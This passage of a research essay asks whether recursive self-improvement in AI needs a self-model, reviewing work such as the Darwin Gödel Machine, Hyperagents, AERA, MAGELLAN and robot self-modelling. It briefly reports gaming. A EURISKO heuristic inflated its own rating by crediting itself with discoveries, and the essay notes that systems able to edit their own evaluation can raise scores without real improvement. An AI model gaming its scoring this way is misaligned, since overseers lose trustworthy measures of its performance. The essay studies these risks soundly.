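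In *Meta-TTL*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2026) built an outside search of this kind for language models. They cite Liu and van der Schaar to support the view that self-improvement is a skill a system can learn. In their main test, one model plays the same text adventure six times. After each attempt, a second model reads the transcripts and rewrites the player's instructions. The second model follows a "meta-prompt" on how to learn from the transcripts, so the meta-prompt is the improvement procedure.

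An outer loop improves the meta-prompt. It runs a full session of six attempts, has a model analyze what went wrong and propose a new meta-prompt, then tests the proposal on several tasks. If scores rise on balance, the new meta-prompt replaces the old one. The meta-prompt stays fixed after the search ends.

Lou and colleagues score each session from 0 to 1, with more weight on later attempts:

| Improvement procedure | Games used in the search | New games |
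|---|---|---|
| Original meta-prompt | 0.215 | 0.286 |
| Best existing method | 0.323 | 0.325 |
| Meta-prompt found by the search | 0.396 | 0.414 |

Each column averages only three games, but the search also beat the best existing methods by 5% to 12% on web navigation and customer service tasks. Some of the advice it found is metacognitive. One meta-prompt tells the second model to check whether a repeated mistake means that the player isn't following its instructions, in which case repeating them won't help. An automatic search with a fixed test of success can therefore produce better ways of learning, including ways for a model to evaluate its own guidance. The result doesn't show that such a search can continue indefinitely, and a large enough change in the tasks might require running it again.

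Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, gave language models much more control over their own revision by asking them to write their own harnesses. A harness is the program around a model that controls what the model sees and remembers, which tools it can use and when it has to act. The models used these harnesses to play ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules players have to discover. After five games, each model received its harness's code, scores and records of play, and could revise the harness or leave it alone. It then did this once more.

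Across 27 runs, the two revisions raised the average score on the five games by 8.42 points, on a scale with a maximum of 100. On 20 games the models had not used for revision, the gain was only 2.80 points, with a 95% interval from −1.44 to 7.35. No model chose to leave its harness unchanged. When the researchers instead picked whichever of a model's three versions had scored best on the five games, the gain on the other 20 was 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68.

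By the standard in Liu and van der Schaar's footnote, the models were exercising metacognitive control over the harness. They could inspect their code and their failures, yet choosing between versions by a simple rule worked at least as well as letting the models choose. The two gains are too close to establish that the rule was better, and Lehmann and Vahdati thought of it after the experiment. Two revisions are also too few to test claims about lasting improvement. However, Lehmann and Vahdati cite another 2026 system, with explicit rules for proposing and accepting changes, whose gains carried over to new tasks during 20 to 40 rounds of revision.

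Liu and van der Schaar warn that an agent left entirely to itself could get stuck in unproductive loops or drift away from human values, so they suggest that people and agents share the metacognitive work. They make a good case that lasting, general improvement requires something to revise the learning procedure, but they don't establish that the learner itself must do this or that it requires a self-model.

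### What a model of one's own ability can add

Even if a self-model is not necessary, it might make improvement much more efficient. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that agents with added metacognitive abilities generally succeed at more tasks and learn more effectively when they have many possible goals. One of the systems that support this conclusion, MAGELLAN, has a self-model in the full sense.

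Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, trained a language model to pursue a large number of goals in a text game called Little-Zoo. Practising goals at random wastes time on those it has already mastered and those it can't yet learn. They therefore had it practise the goals on which its performance was changing fastest. For a goal g, the measure is

|C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|,

where C is the estimated chance of success. If the chance has risen from 20% to 50%, the goal scores 0.3. A goal that stays at 95% scores 0. One that has fallen from 60% to 40% scores 0.2, so the system also practises what it is forgetting.

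C is hard to estimate. One option is to pause training at regular intervals and test every goal, but with 1,000 goals and 20 attempts at each, every check takes 20,000 attempts. Another is to update the estimate for a goal only when the agent practises it. This takes little extra computation but misses how practising one goal affects the agent's ability to achieve others.

MAGELLAN instead trains a predictor on the agent's recent goals and results to estimate the agent's chance of achieving a given goal. Because the predictor builds on a language model, it represents similar goals in similar ways. Success at growing one kind of plant, for example, can raise the predicted chance of growing another.

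With MAGELLAN, the agent mastered all the goals. The older methods failed unless experts grouped the goals for them, and MAGELLAN did about as well as a method with this help. It was also the only method that fully mastered the goals when Gaven and colleagues added new ones during training.

This is good evidence that a self-model can be useful, since it saved the agent many tests, or the experts much work. But MAGELLAN learned its self-model through input-output fitting, with a goal as the input and whether the agent succeeds as the output, so fitting and self-models are not entirely separate alternatives. The predictor does not need self-location either. It uses a separately trained version of the language model, and it could learn to predict another agent's success from that agent's results. The designers also wrote the rule that turns its predictions into a choice of goals, so part of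 the metacognition is still extrinsic.

### Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky argues that self-understanding allows improvements that a blind search would never reach. In *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), he describes a seed AI as a system designed to understand and modify itself, and to keep doing so as it improves. It would know what each part of its code is for and how the parts work together to produce thought. It could then predict which changes would make it think better, and thinking better would help it find further changes.

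A blind search has the same trouble as evolution when changes help only in combination. If an improvement requires five coordinated changes to a program, with 1,000 options for each, the search might have to try as many as 10¹⁵ combinations. If understanding the program narrows each change to ten plausible options, only 100,000 combinations remain.

In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky illustrated the point with EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. EURISKO used heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which could modify other heuristics and themselves. It designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years in a row. But its self-modifications did not lead to enough further improvements, and it eventually stalled. Yudkowsky's explanation is that EURISKO had access to its own heuristics but lacked insight, by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip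 most of a search.

EURISKO also shows that a system's access to itself can be harmful if the test of success is weak. Lenat found that one heuristic had gained a high rating by adding its own name to the list of those responsible for valuable discoveries.

The seed AI argument makes a strong case for understanding the program being improved. But when two AIs adjust each other's code, each needs to understand only the other. The argument therefore supports the need for a good third-person description of the program and a theory of how such programs work.

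Lou and colleagues provide some evidence that informed changes need fewer trials. They trained the same small model to guide a player in two ways. Reinforcement learning adjusted its weights according to its scores, while their outer loop read the transcripts and rewrote its meta-prompt. The outer loop used 350 trial runs, compared with 1,920 for reinforcement learning, but did slightly better on the games used in training (0.164 against 0.150) and clearly better on new ones (0.232 against 0.174). The two methods changed different things, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of insight. It also involved one model reading about the performance of others, which is not self-understanding.

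Today's systems also pose a problem for the argument. Yudkowsky's proposal suits a program with readable code, in which each part has a purpose that the AI can look up. A neural network would learn little about why it thinks well from reading its own code or weights. It can run experiments on itself, but an outside researcher can also run experiments on it. Lehmann and Vahdati's models had readable harnesses and records of their failures, but they still often made changes that didn't help on new games.

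### AERA, a system designed around self-modelling

In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013), Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues approach the question from engineering. They wanted to build controllers for machines such as robots and power grids that could keep learning after deployment. They assume that such a controller will never have enough knowledge, computing power or time, and that its surroundings may change in ways its designers did not foresee.

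The paper derives nine requirements from these assumptions. The system must pursue the goals its designers gave it, work for long periods without their help, and handle new kinds of tasks. It must model its environment, plan and predict at the same time, control its attention, cope with uncertain information, and form abstractions. It also "must be able to model itself."

They argue that lasting improvement needs self-knowledge for two reasons. First, the system has to predict how it will react to a situation and whether its reaction will succeed. Second, it has to adapt its behaviour to the resources it has. For instance, if it is running out of time, it should work on the most urgent goals and postpone the rest.

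Their design is called AERA, short for Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture. Its knowledge consists of many small models, each linking two patterns. For example, one model might link closing a robot's fingers around a cup to holding the cup. When AERA observes the first pattern, the model predicts the second. When AERA has the second pattern as a goal, the same model sets the first as a subgoal.

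AERA records each time it uses a model, whether its predictions and goals succeed, and whether its calculations finish on time. It treats these records as inputs, just as it does data from cameras and other sensors. It can therefore learn about its own operation with the same methods it uses to learn about cups. For example, it might learn that its predictions arrive late whenever it pursues more than 50 goals at once.

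AERA runs its models more often when they predict well and eventually deletes those that predict badly. A scheduler gives computing time to the calculations that seem most valuable for the system's current goals. As its models improve, AERA can better estimate which calculations are worthwhile, which frees resources for more learning.

AERA's improvement is "bounded" because it can't rewrite the program that runs its models. Its designers also kept it from changing how it manages its motivations, so that it could not remove the constraints they had imposed. They gave it a small initial set of models and goals, called the seed.

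The AERA prototype learned to hold a conversation in real time, using speech and gestures, by observing people. After watching a mock television interview, it could play either the interviewer or the guest. This is impressive for a system that started with so little knowledge, but we can't tell from a demonstration of the whole system how much self-modelling contributed. To find out, one would have to remove the records of AERA's own operation from its inputs and see whether it learned more slowly or made worse use of its time.

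Managing resources is the weaker of the two reasons for self-modelling. A phone can dim its screen when the battery is low using only a battery reading and a rule. Predicting whether one's own reactions will succeed does require a self-model in the full sense. Such prediction matters most when mistakes do serious harm and there is no time to experiment, as in controlling a power grid. A chess program in a sealed computer can lose a million games without harm, so it has less need to predict its own mistakes.

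AERA also doesn't require a special form of self-knowledge. Nivel and colleagues say that one instance of AERA can monitor and control another. The monitoring instance would then model a separate system, using the same kind of records that the monitored instance could have used to model itself.

More recent designs give the self-model an even larger role. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes agents that keep a detailed record of their own identity, abilities, limits and history, but it reports no implementation.

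### Pearl and the effects of changing oneself

The computer scientist Judea Pearl has criticised machine learning for a different reason, arguing that most of it is curve fitting, which alone can't answer causal questions. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he separates such questions into three levels. The lowest, association, concerns what we can infer from one observation about another. The next, intervention, concerns what will happen if we change something. The highest, counterfactuals, concerns what would have happened if we had acted differently.

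A system that wants to improve itself faces questions about intervention. Suppose it asks, "Would I learn faster with a different learning rule?" It has used rules A and B on 100 tasks each and recorded how often it mastered a task within an hour:

| Learning rule | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 of 90 (90%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 84% |
| B | 10 of 10 (100%) | 36 of 90 (40%) | 46% |

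Rule B did better on both easy and hard tasks, but the system had mostly used rule A for easy tasks and B for hard ones. A system that looks only at the totals will therefore conclude that A is much better. The totals correctly predict how often it will succeed if it keeps choosing rules as before, but they wrongly predict what will happen if it switches to one rule for everything.

Pearl writes do(rule) for setting the rule by intervention. If the difficulty d of the task is the only thing that affects both the choice of rule and the result, then

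P(success | do(rule)) = Σ P(success | rule, d) × P(d),

where the sum covers easy and hard tasks. Half the tasks are easy, so the figure is 60% for rule A and 70% for rule B. The records alone don't justify this calculation. The system also has to know that difficulty is the right thing to adjust for, and this is causal knowledge about how it chooses its rules and learns.

Pearl draws a similar conclusion about machines that learn from regret. In his view, to use the thought "I should have acted differently", a machine needs a causal model of the world, a causal model of its own software, and a memory of how its intentions led to events. He adds that the model of its software can be superficial.

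But the system can also answer its question by experiment. It can make two copies of itself, give one rule A and the other rule B, assign tasks at random, and count how many each copy masters. Because the assignment is random, neither copy will tend to get easier tasks. The experiment measures the effect of switching rules, even if nobody has a causal model of why one rule works better. An ordinary fitting procedure can then learn from the results, since the data come from interventions. Pearl's objection therefore applies much less to systems that generate data by running experiments than to systems that fit passive records.

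Software even has an advantage over people at the highest of Pearl's levels, counterfactuals. A program can often return to a saved state, use the same random numbers, change only the learning rule and run again, while a person can't go back and study differently for an exam they failed. If the environment can also be reset, the second run shows what would have happened under the new rule, so no model is needed to predict it.

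Comparing rules by trial and error can take many trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70% at the usual standard of statistical significance, the system needs about 350 tasks for each rule. That may be easy for one comparison, but 20 on/off settings have about a million combinations, and testing each on 350 tasks would take about 370 million tasks. If the system knew that the settings did not affect one another, it could test them one at a time with about 14,000 tasks. Causal knowledge can thus make an otherwise impractical search practical, though an outside researcher could use the same knowledge to plan the same experiments.

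Trials on copies also can't settle every question about the long run. If rule B helps the system learn faster for a month but leaves it less able to learn a year later, the wrong rule will look better in a month-long trial. The system could run the trial for a year, but then it couldn't use the result during that year. With a causal model of its own learning, it might predict the problem sooner. But the model would have to be right about a stage of development the system has not yet reached, and no record of the system's past could fully confirm that.

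## Agents that rewrite their own code

A system that can run trials on modified copies of itself has less need for a causal model of its own learning. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a coding program, relies entirely on such trials. It edits its own source code, tests the result and keeps every version that still works. A later system, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that proposes the edits. The researchers compared each system with versions missing one of its parts, which is close to a direct test of what self-improvement requires.

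### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept the Gödel machine's idea of a program that rewrites itself but replaced its proofs with benchmark tests. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot be proven beneficial in practice. A testing tool that helps in one setup, for example, may confuse the system in another.

The DGM edits the harness around a language model, while the model itself stays frozen. The first version of the harness has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. Starting from this version, the system goes through the following steps 80 times:

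1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few working offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it attempted, then proposes one improvement. It writes the proposal in the form of a feature request that a programmer might post on GitHub.
3. The parent receives the request as an ordinary programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a new agent.
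4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it does well enough, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

The last step lets the system build on agents that look like failures at first. In the main experiment, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents.

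On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, about level with the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's organisers had reproduced. On the other benchmark, Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a sample of 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. Luck may explain much of the difference between the two Polyglot gains. An agent that can solve 30% of all such tasks will typically solve between 17% and 43% of a random 50, so the highest scorer among 80 agents probably had an easy sample.

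Some of the gains carried over between benchmarks, which suggests that the agents hadn't just specialised in the one they were improved on. Specialisation was a concern on SWE-bench because the model that proposed improvements could read the hidden tests for the task it was analysing, although the agents couldn't see them while they worked. The best agent from SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the starting agent's share. The best agent from Polyglot made a smaller gain on SWE-bench, raising the score from 20.0% to 24.5%. The improvements also carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the older Claude model used during the search, the starting agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the improved one 59.5%.

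Some of the gain probably came from doing more work on each task. The improved workflows included making several attempts and having a model choose the best solution. An agent with a 30% chance of solving a task has a 66% chance of producing at least one correct solution in three independent attempts.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran two reduced versions. In the first, the starting agent made every edit, so later agents never used their improved skills to build the next one. Its scores rose at first but soon levelled off. The second version kept no archive. Each new agent replaced the previous one as long as it could still edit code, so one bad edit made all later progress harder. The full system outperformed both versions on both benchmarks.

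*From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) compiles the DGM's published results without repeating the experiments. It includes a more direct measure of skill at self-editing, the percentage of agents produced that could still edit code. On SWE-bench, this was 51.3% for the full system and 32.5% for each reduced version. With 80 agents per run, these percentages correspond to 41 and 26 agents, so they probably come from one run of each version.

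A likely reason the DGM's edits became safer is that the system gave itself a tool to replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, which leaves less room for accidents. The tool works on any program. The agents got better at improving themselves because they got better at editing code, including their own.

### Hyperagents

This link between skill and self-improvement disappears when the task isn't coding. An agent that gets better at writing poetry doesn't get better at editing its own source code as a result. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the DGM paper, tries to remove this dependence on coding by making the improvement procedure itself editable.

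A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as reviewing a paper, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own part of it. (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues call any computable program an agent, so neither part needs a goal in the stricter sense.) The first meta agent is very simple. It receives the locations of the code and earlier test results, the number of rounds left, and an instruction to modify any part of the code. The system lacks the DGM's long, fixed prompt for working out what to improve.

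The language model again stayed frozen, and the system couldn't edit the tasks, the evaluation or the number of rounds. In the main experiments it also couldn't edit the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran each method five times for 100 rounds and reported the median score on tasks the agents had never seen.

In paper review, the agent had to predict whether a leading conference had accepted or rejected an AI research paper. In robot reward design, it wrote the reward function used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The system practised on rewards for walking forward, while the test required a reward for getting the robot's body as high as possible, which jumping achieves better than standing tall.

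| Version | Paper review (95% interval) | Robot reward design (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Meta agent held fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM customised by hand for each domain | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
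| Existing human-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The contrast between 0.710 and 0.0 on paper review overstates the difference in judgement. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues explain that the starting agent scored 0.0 because its answers were in the wrong format. In one run, a version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time, so an agent with no judgement can score about 0.5. A final score of 0.0 therefore almost certainly means that an agent still wasn't giving usable answers. When the meta agent was held constant, at least three of the five runs ended that way. The full system corrected the format and then gained perhaps 20 percentage points in real accuracy.

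The robot results are more informative because the starting agent sometimes produced a working reward. The score rose from 0.060 to 0.213 with a fixed meta agent and to 0.372 with an editable one. Making the meta agent editable clearly helped, but the fixed one was little more than a one-line instruction. A better fixed procedure did much better. When the researchers rewrote the DGM's prompt by hand for each domain, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, and the full system's lead over it was not statistically significant.

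That last result comes from only five runs, so it doesn't show that the two methods are equally good. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a test that compares results in pairs. With five pairs, it can reach the usual standard of significance only if every pair favours the same method and the researchers test for a difference in one direction. The experiment does show that a system can work out for itself much of what a designer would otherwise have to supply.

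The same paper partially replicates the DGM. Over five runs on Polyglot, the new system improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark, similar to the original's rise to 30.7%. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also list several successors to the DGM, including *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), in which agents share their experience. They say that these systems, like the DGM, get better at improving themselves mainly within coding.

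### Measuring the ability to improve

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues moved the meta agents to a domain they had never worked in, to test whether the agents had learned something general. The new task was to assign one of four grades to solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

They measured success with imp@50, short for "improvement at 50". A meta agent M starts with a task agent A and may produce up to 50 new task agents from A and its descendants. Write A* for the one with the best score on a validation set, and S for the score on a separate test set. Then

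imp@50(M, A) = S(A*) − S(A).

If A scores 0.20 and the chosen agent scores 0.55, for example, imp@50 is 0.35. The meta agent can't change during the 50 rounds, so imp@50 measures how good it already is at improving task agents.

The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on paper review and robots. They chose the ones whose descendants had improved most over them, not those with the highest scores, and gave less weight to gains that took many generations. They then tested the two parts of each hyperagent separately, using the simple starting version wherever they didn't carry a part over:

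| Part carried over | Median imp@50 | Five runs, in order of size |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. Again, some of it came from fixing the output format, which had caused the starting grader to score 0.0, whereas guessing among four grades would score 0.25. But all five experienced meta agents raised the grader's score far above 0.25, while four of the five inexperienced ones barely raised it. Meta agents from the hand-customised DGM had a median imp@50 of 0.0, so they had not acquired the same general skill.

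The advantage of starting from experienced hyperagents was mostly a head start. When the system could keep editing its meta agent for 200 rounds, it scored 0.640 starting from the experienced hyperagents and 0.610 starting from the simple one. The difference was not significant. A human-made grader scored 0.670. When the researchers started the system with that grader and an experienced meta agent, the score rose to 0.700. On the full set of grading problems, accuracy rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

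Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish unbounded or accelerating improvement. In their experiments, progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

### What the agents know about themselves

These comparisons changed which agents could edit which code, but none removed a self-model. With the meta agent fixed, the system still had access to the code and past scores of the agents it was editing, and the same language model interpreted them. This third-person description was the same in both versions, so it can't explain why the full system did better.

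The systems also do not need to be told that the code is their own. The DGM's prompt refers to "the coding agent" and requests a plan to improve "the agent's coding ability". The first hyperagent's instruction refers only to the code at a certain file location. A model might work out that it is looking at the program it is running in, but these instructions do not require it to. It only needs to know where the code is, as was true of the script that improved an oracle.

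In several experiments, the model that edited the program was also different from the one that did the task. On paper review, Claude 4.5 Sonnet edited the program and GPT-4o wrote the reviews. On Polyglot, a Claude model edited a harness that ran OpenAI's o3-mini during tests. Any insight Claude had into its own weaknesses would have been of little use, since it had to learn how another company's model behaved. The "self" that improved was the whole program, which combined two models, and neither had to represent itself.

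The hyperagents did develop something closer to a self-model over time. Without being told to, they wrote code to track their scores across versions and store conclusions in a memory file. In one run, the file recorded that version 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and that version 66 had become far too lenient, accepting 94% of papers. Another note listed words such as "fair" in the prompt as a cause. The system then wrote stricter rules and predicted, or at least aimed for, an accuracy of 62% to 64% in the next version.

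Using records to forecast the next version's behaviour is a simple form of self-modelling, and using the forecast to decide what to change is metacognition. This metacognition is intrinsic by Liu and van der Schaar's standard, because the designers didn't write the parts that carry it out. However, the records refer to versions by number, and an engineer could keep the same file about someone else's program.

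We also don't know how much the records helped. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues credit memory and score tracking with much of the transfer to mathematics grading, but they base this on reading the code, and the experienced meta agents differed from the simple one in many other ways. Deleting only the memory and the score tracker from an experienced meta agent would show whether imp@50 falls without them.

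### Separating self-knowledge from skill at editing

The simplest test of self-location would be to give a model the same harness, logs and tools in two conditions, and vary only whether researchers tell it that it is running in that harness or that the harness belongs to a different system. If knowing that the harness is its own helps, the model should improve it more when told so.

The test could be small. In the five runs that carried over only the meta agent, imp@50 had a standard deviation of about 0.045. If other runs vary by a similar amount, 13 runs with each label would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05.

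A label can't reveal whether a system has useful knowledge of itself that it doesn't recognise as such. For that, researchers could take two systems, A and B, and have each one edit both harnesses. Suppose the gains, in percentage points, were as follows:

| Editor | Gain for A's harness | Gain for B's harness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 14 |
| B | 12 | 10 |

A is the better editor, and its harness is easier to improve. The average gain is (20 + 10)/2 = 15 points when a system edits its own harness and (14 + 12)/2 = 13 points when it edits the other's. The 2-point difference is the advantage of working on oneself. If each system edited only its own harness, we couldn't tell this advantage apart from A's greater skill.

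The DGM's comparison with a fixed editor has this problem. In the full system, each agent edits its own code. In the reduced version, the starting agent edits every agent's code, but it is also the least capable editor. A fairer comparison would have an equally capable relative from the archive edit each agent. If the relatives did just as well, improvement would depend on the editor's skill and not on whether it was editing itself.

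The transfer experiment already provides some evidence of this kind. The median imp@50 was 0.630 when both agents were carried over, so that the meta agent worked on the task agent it had developed alongside, and 0.620 when only the meta agent was carried over and it worked on a task agent from before that development. The shared history gave it almost no advantage. This evidence is limited because both task agents began at 0.0 on mathematics, so there may have been little useful history to know about. But these meta agents had become good at improving a program other than themselves, and the measure of their "ability to improve" reflects that skill.

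Research on whether models recognise their own code also suggests that self-knowledge plays a small role. *Style, Not Self* (2026) tested whether language models could pick out their own solutions to programming problems, among other tasks, without being trained to, and found that they mostly could not. When asked which of two solutions a named model had written, the models were right at most 82% of the time, on a pair of models whose solutions could be told apart 89% of the time by length alone. For two other pairs, every model did worse than chance. A model might recognise its own harness more easily, because a harness contains more clues than a short solution, such as the names of the tools the model is using.

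Knowing that the code is its own could even put an agent at a disadvantage. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models often rate the same output more favourably when the context implies that they produced it. An agent with this bias would overlook faults in its own code that it would notice in another agent's.

### Does making more parts editable raise the ceiling?

Schaul gives a general argument for letting a system edit as much of itself as possible. Suppose part of a system is fixed at a setting c₀, and learning can change only the other parts, θ. Write J(c, θ) for the system's performance. If learning can also change c, then

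max J(c, θ) over all c and θ ≥ max J(c₀, θ) over all θ,

because the system can always leave c at c₀. Making a part editable therefore can't lower the best performance that is possible in principle. It may not raise it either, if c₀ was already the best setting.

Schaul cautions that learning dynamics could get in the way. The inequality compares the best settings that exist, but a learning system may never find them or may lose them after it does. In the DGM, for example, agents can edit their own editing tools and so can break them, as about half the new agents did. An agent that can no longer edit can't restore the old setting, though the argument assumes it could. The archive solves this problem by keeping the parent, and because the agents can't edit the archive, the other parts can safely be left editable.

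Earlier systems used a similar safeguard. According to Ren and colleagues, Schmidhuber's "success-story algorithm" of the 1990s undid self-modifications unless rewards came in faster over the long run.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the proviso more directly by making the choice of parents editable. Their usual rule gives each agent a weight of

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1/(1 + n),

where α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive, and n is the number of its offspring that run. If m is 0.50, an agent that scores 0.50 and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores only 0.40 but has no offspring gets 0.27, so the system is more likely to build on the weaker agent.

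In the new experiment, the system first chose parents at random but could rewrite the rule for choosing them. In all five runs it soon wrote a version of a well-known method that adds a bonus for agents with few offspring. Several runs also increased the bonus when progress stalled. The average score across paper review and robot design was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the editable rule and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule.

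None of these differences was statistically significant, but their order fits both halves of Schaul's argument. The editable system could have written the researchers' rule, so its best possible performance was at least as good, but it ended up with more complicated rules that seem to have worked less well. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suggest that the added complexity hurt performance by making the rules more sensitive.

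Schaul separates the range of parts a system can change from its insight into its own workings, and the inequality concerns only the first. It holds whether the system studies a part before editing it, a random mutation changes the part, or a second system edits it. So although his ideal agent can observe every part of itself as well as modify it, his argument does not support the need for self-knowledge. Insight might help the system find a better setting, but that is a claim about the search and needs separate evidence.

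The language model is the largest fixed part of both systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it limits the DGM, and suggest that a future version could rewrite its own training script to produce a new model. They left this out because training such models takes too much computing power. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues suspect that the fixed tasks and evaluation may also explain why progress levelled off.

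The evaluation is the riskiest part to make editable. A system that can change how it is scored can raise its score by making the test easier, without improving by an outside measure. The main distinction in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* is between "bounded self-refinement", where a system improves against a fixed outside evaluator, and "open-ended" improvement, where it also changes its own criteria. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers the survey covers are about the bounded kind.

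Letting a system choose its own tasks raises a milder version of the same difficulty. Schaul imagines an agent that invents games, each with clear rules and a score, and decides which ones to play. The score measures how well the agent played, but not whether the game was worth playing. One candidate for measuring a game's worth is learning progress, which MAGELLAN used to choose its goals. Schaul considers it an open question whether such a measure would keep the games varied and relevant to what the observer cares about.

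## Robots and networks given a model of themselves

Researchers have built self-models into robots and small neural networks, instead of waiting for the models to form during training, and compared the same systems with and without them. Neither the work on AERA nor the experiments with self-editing agents made this comparison. The clearest benefit of a self-model so far is that a damaged robot can recover after only a few test movements.

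A robot's self-model usually describes its body, not its software. It still counts as a self-model because the robot uses it to predict its own movements or sensor readings.

### A robot that infers its own shape

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot that had to work out how its own parts fitted together. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured the tilt of its body. Its software could simulate any flat arrangement of eight limb segments, but it started without knowing which arrangement was the real one. It found out as follows:

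1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. The software generates 15 candidate models of the body and adjusts them until their simulated movements produce similar readings.
3. It searches for a new movement about which the candidates disagree as much as possible.
4. The robot makes that movement, and the software revises the candidates to fit all the readings so far.

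Suppose one candidate model has four whole legs and another is missing the lower half of its left front leg. If the robot lifts that leg, both models might predict a tilt of 3 degrees, so the movement would not distinguish them. If it leans on the leg, the first might predict 5 degrees and the second 25, so a single tilt reading would show which is more accurate.

After 16 movements, the software takes the best model and uses it in simulation to search for a way to walk. The robot tries to walk only after this search. The whole process uses about 250,000 simulations but few physical movements. Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover that made hundreds of thousands of test movements might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

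The researchers compared this method with two versions that chose their test movements at random. The full method found the correct body plan in 13 of 30 runs, and the random versions did so in 7 and 8. With so few runs, luck could explain the difference. The results after damage are more convincing. When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the full method's estimates of the leg's new length were off by 2.2 cm on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 cm for the random versions. The robot then used a corrected model to find a new gait.

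All three versions built self-models, so this comparison measures the value of choosing informative movements, not of having a self-model. The robot improves itself in a limited sense, because it learns to walk using data from its own movements. But once the model matches the body, the robot has little left to learn this way.

### Recovery without a diagnosis

A robot can also recover without working out what broke. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) gave a six-legged robot a map of about 13,000 gaits, each with a predicted speed. The map sorts gaits by how much of the time each leg touches the ground. Before deployment, a program spent about two weeks building the map by testing 40 million gait variations in a simulation of the undamaged robot.

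When the real robot slows down, it tries a promising gait from the map and measures its speed. It then corrects its predictions for similar gaits. After one test, and ignoring measurement noise, the new prediction for a gait x is

new prediction(x) = P(x) + k(x, y) × (measured speed of y − P(y)),

where P is the speed on the map, y is the gait the robot tested, and k measures how similar the two gaits are, from 1 for identical gaits to nearly 0 for very different ones.

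Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres per second for gait A, but the robot reaches only 0.10. The predicted speed for gait B, which uses the legs in much the same way (k = 0.8), then drops from 0.28 to 0.12. The prediction for gait C, which relies on other legs (k = 0.1), drops only from 0.25 to 0.23, so the robot tries C next. It has learned to avoid gaits similar to A without finding out that, for example, its middle left leg is missing.

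Cully and colleagues tested four kinds of damage, including the loss of two legs. The robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to find a gait that worked. Its new gaits reached 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with about 0.04 for a standard hand-designed gait.

This robot had no model of its damaged body, but its map was another kind of self-model because it predicted how well the robot would perform. The predictions came from a simulation of the intact body, which the robot's designers supplied. The comparison with Bongard's robot is therefore between two kinds of self-model, and a model of the robot's abilities was enough for rapid recovery.

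Cully and colleagues also tested a standard search that adjusted the gait's 36 parameters without the map, and it found no working gait. They attribute the map's success mainly to its reduction of those 36 parameters to six features of a gait. The robot may have benefited more from a well-organised set of options than from accurate predictions about itself.

According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), learning a new self-model takes a lot of data but can cope with very large changes to the robot. Methods that adapt behaviour directly often depend on the damaged robot still resembling the simulation of the intact one. Correcting the predictions won't help if damage ruins every gait on the map.

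### Robots that learn what they look like

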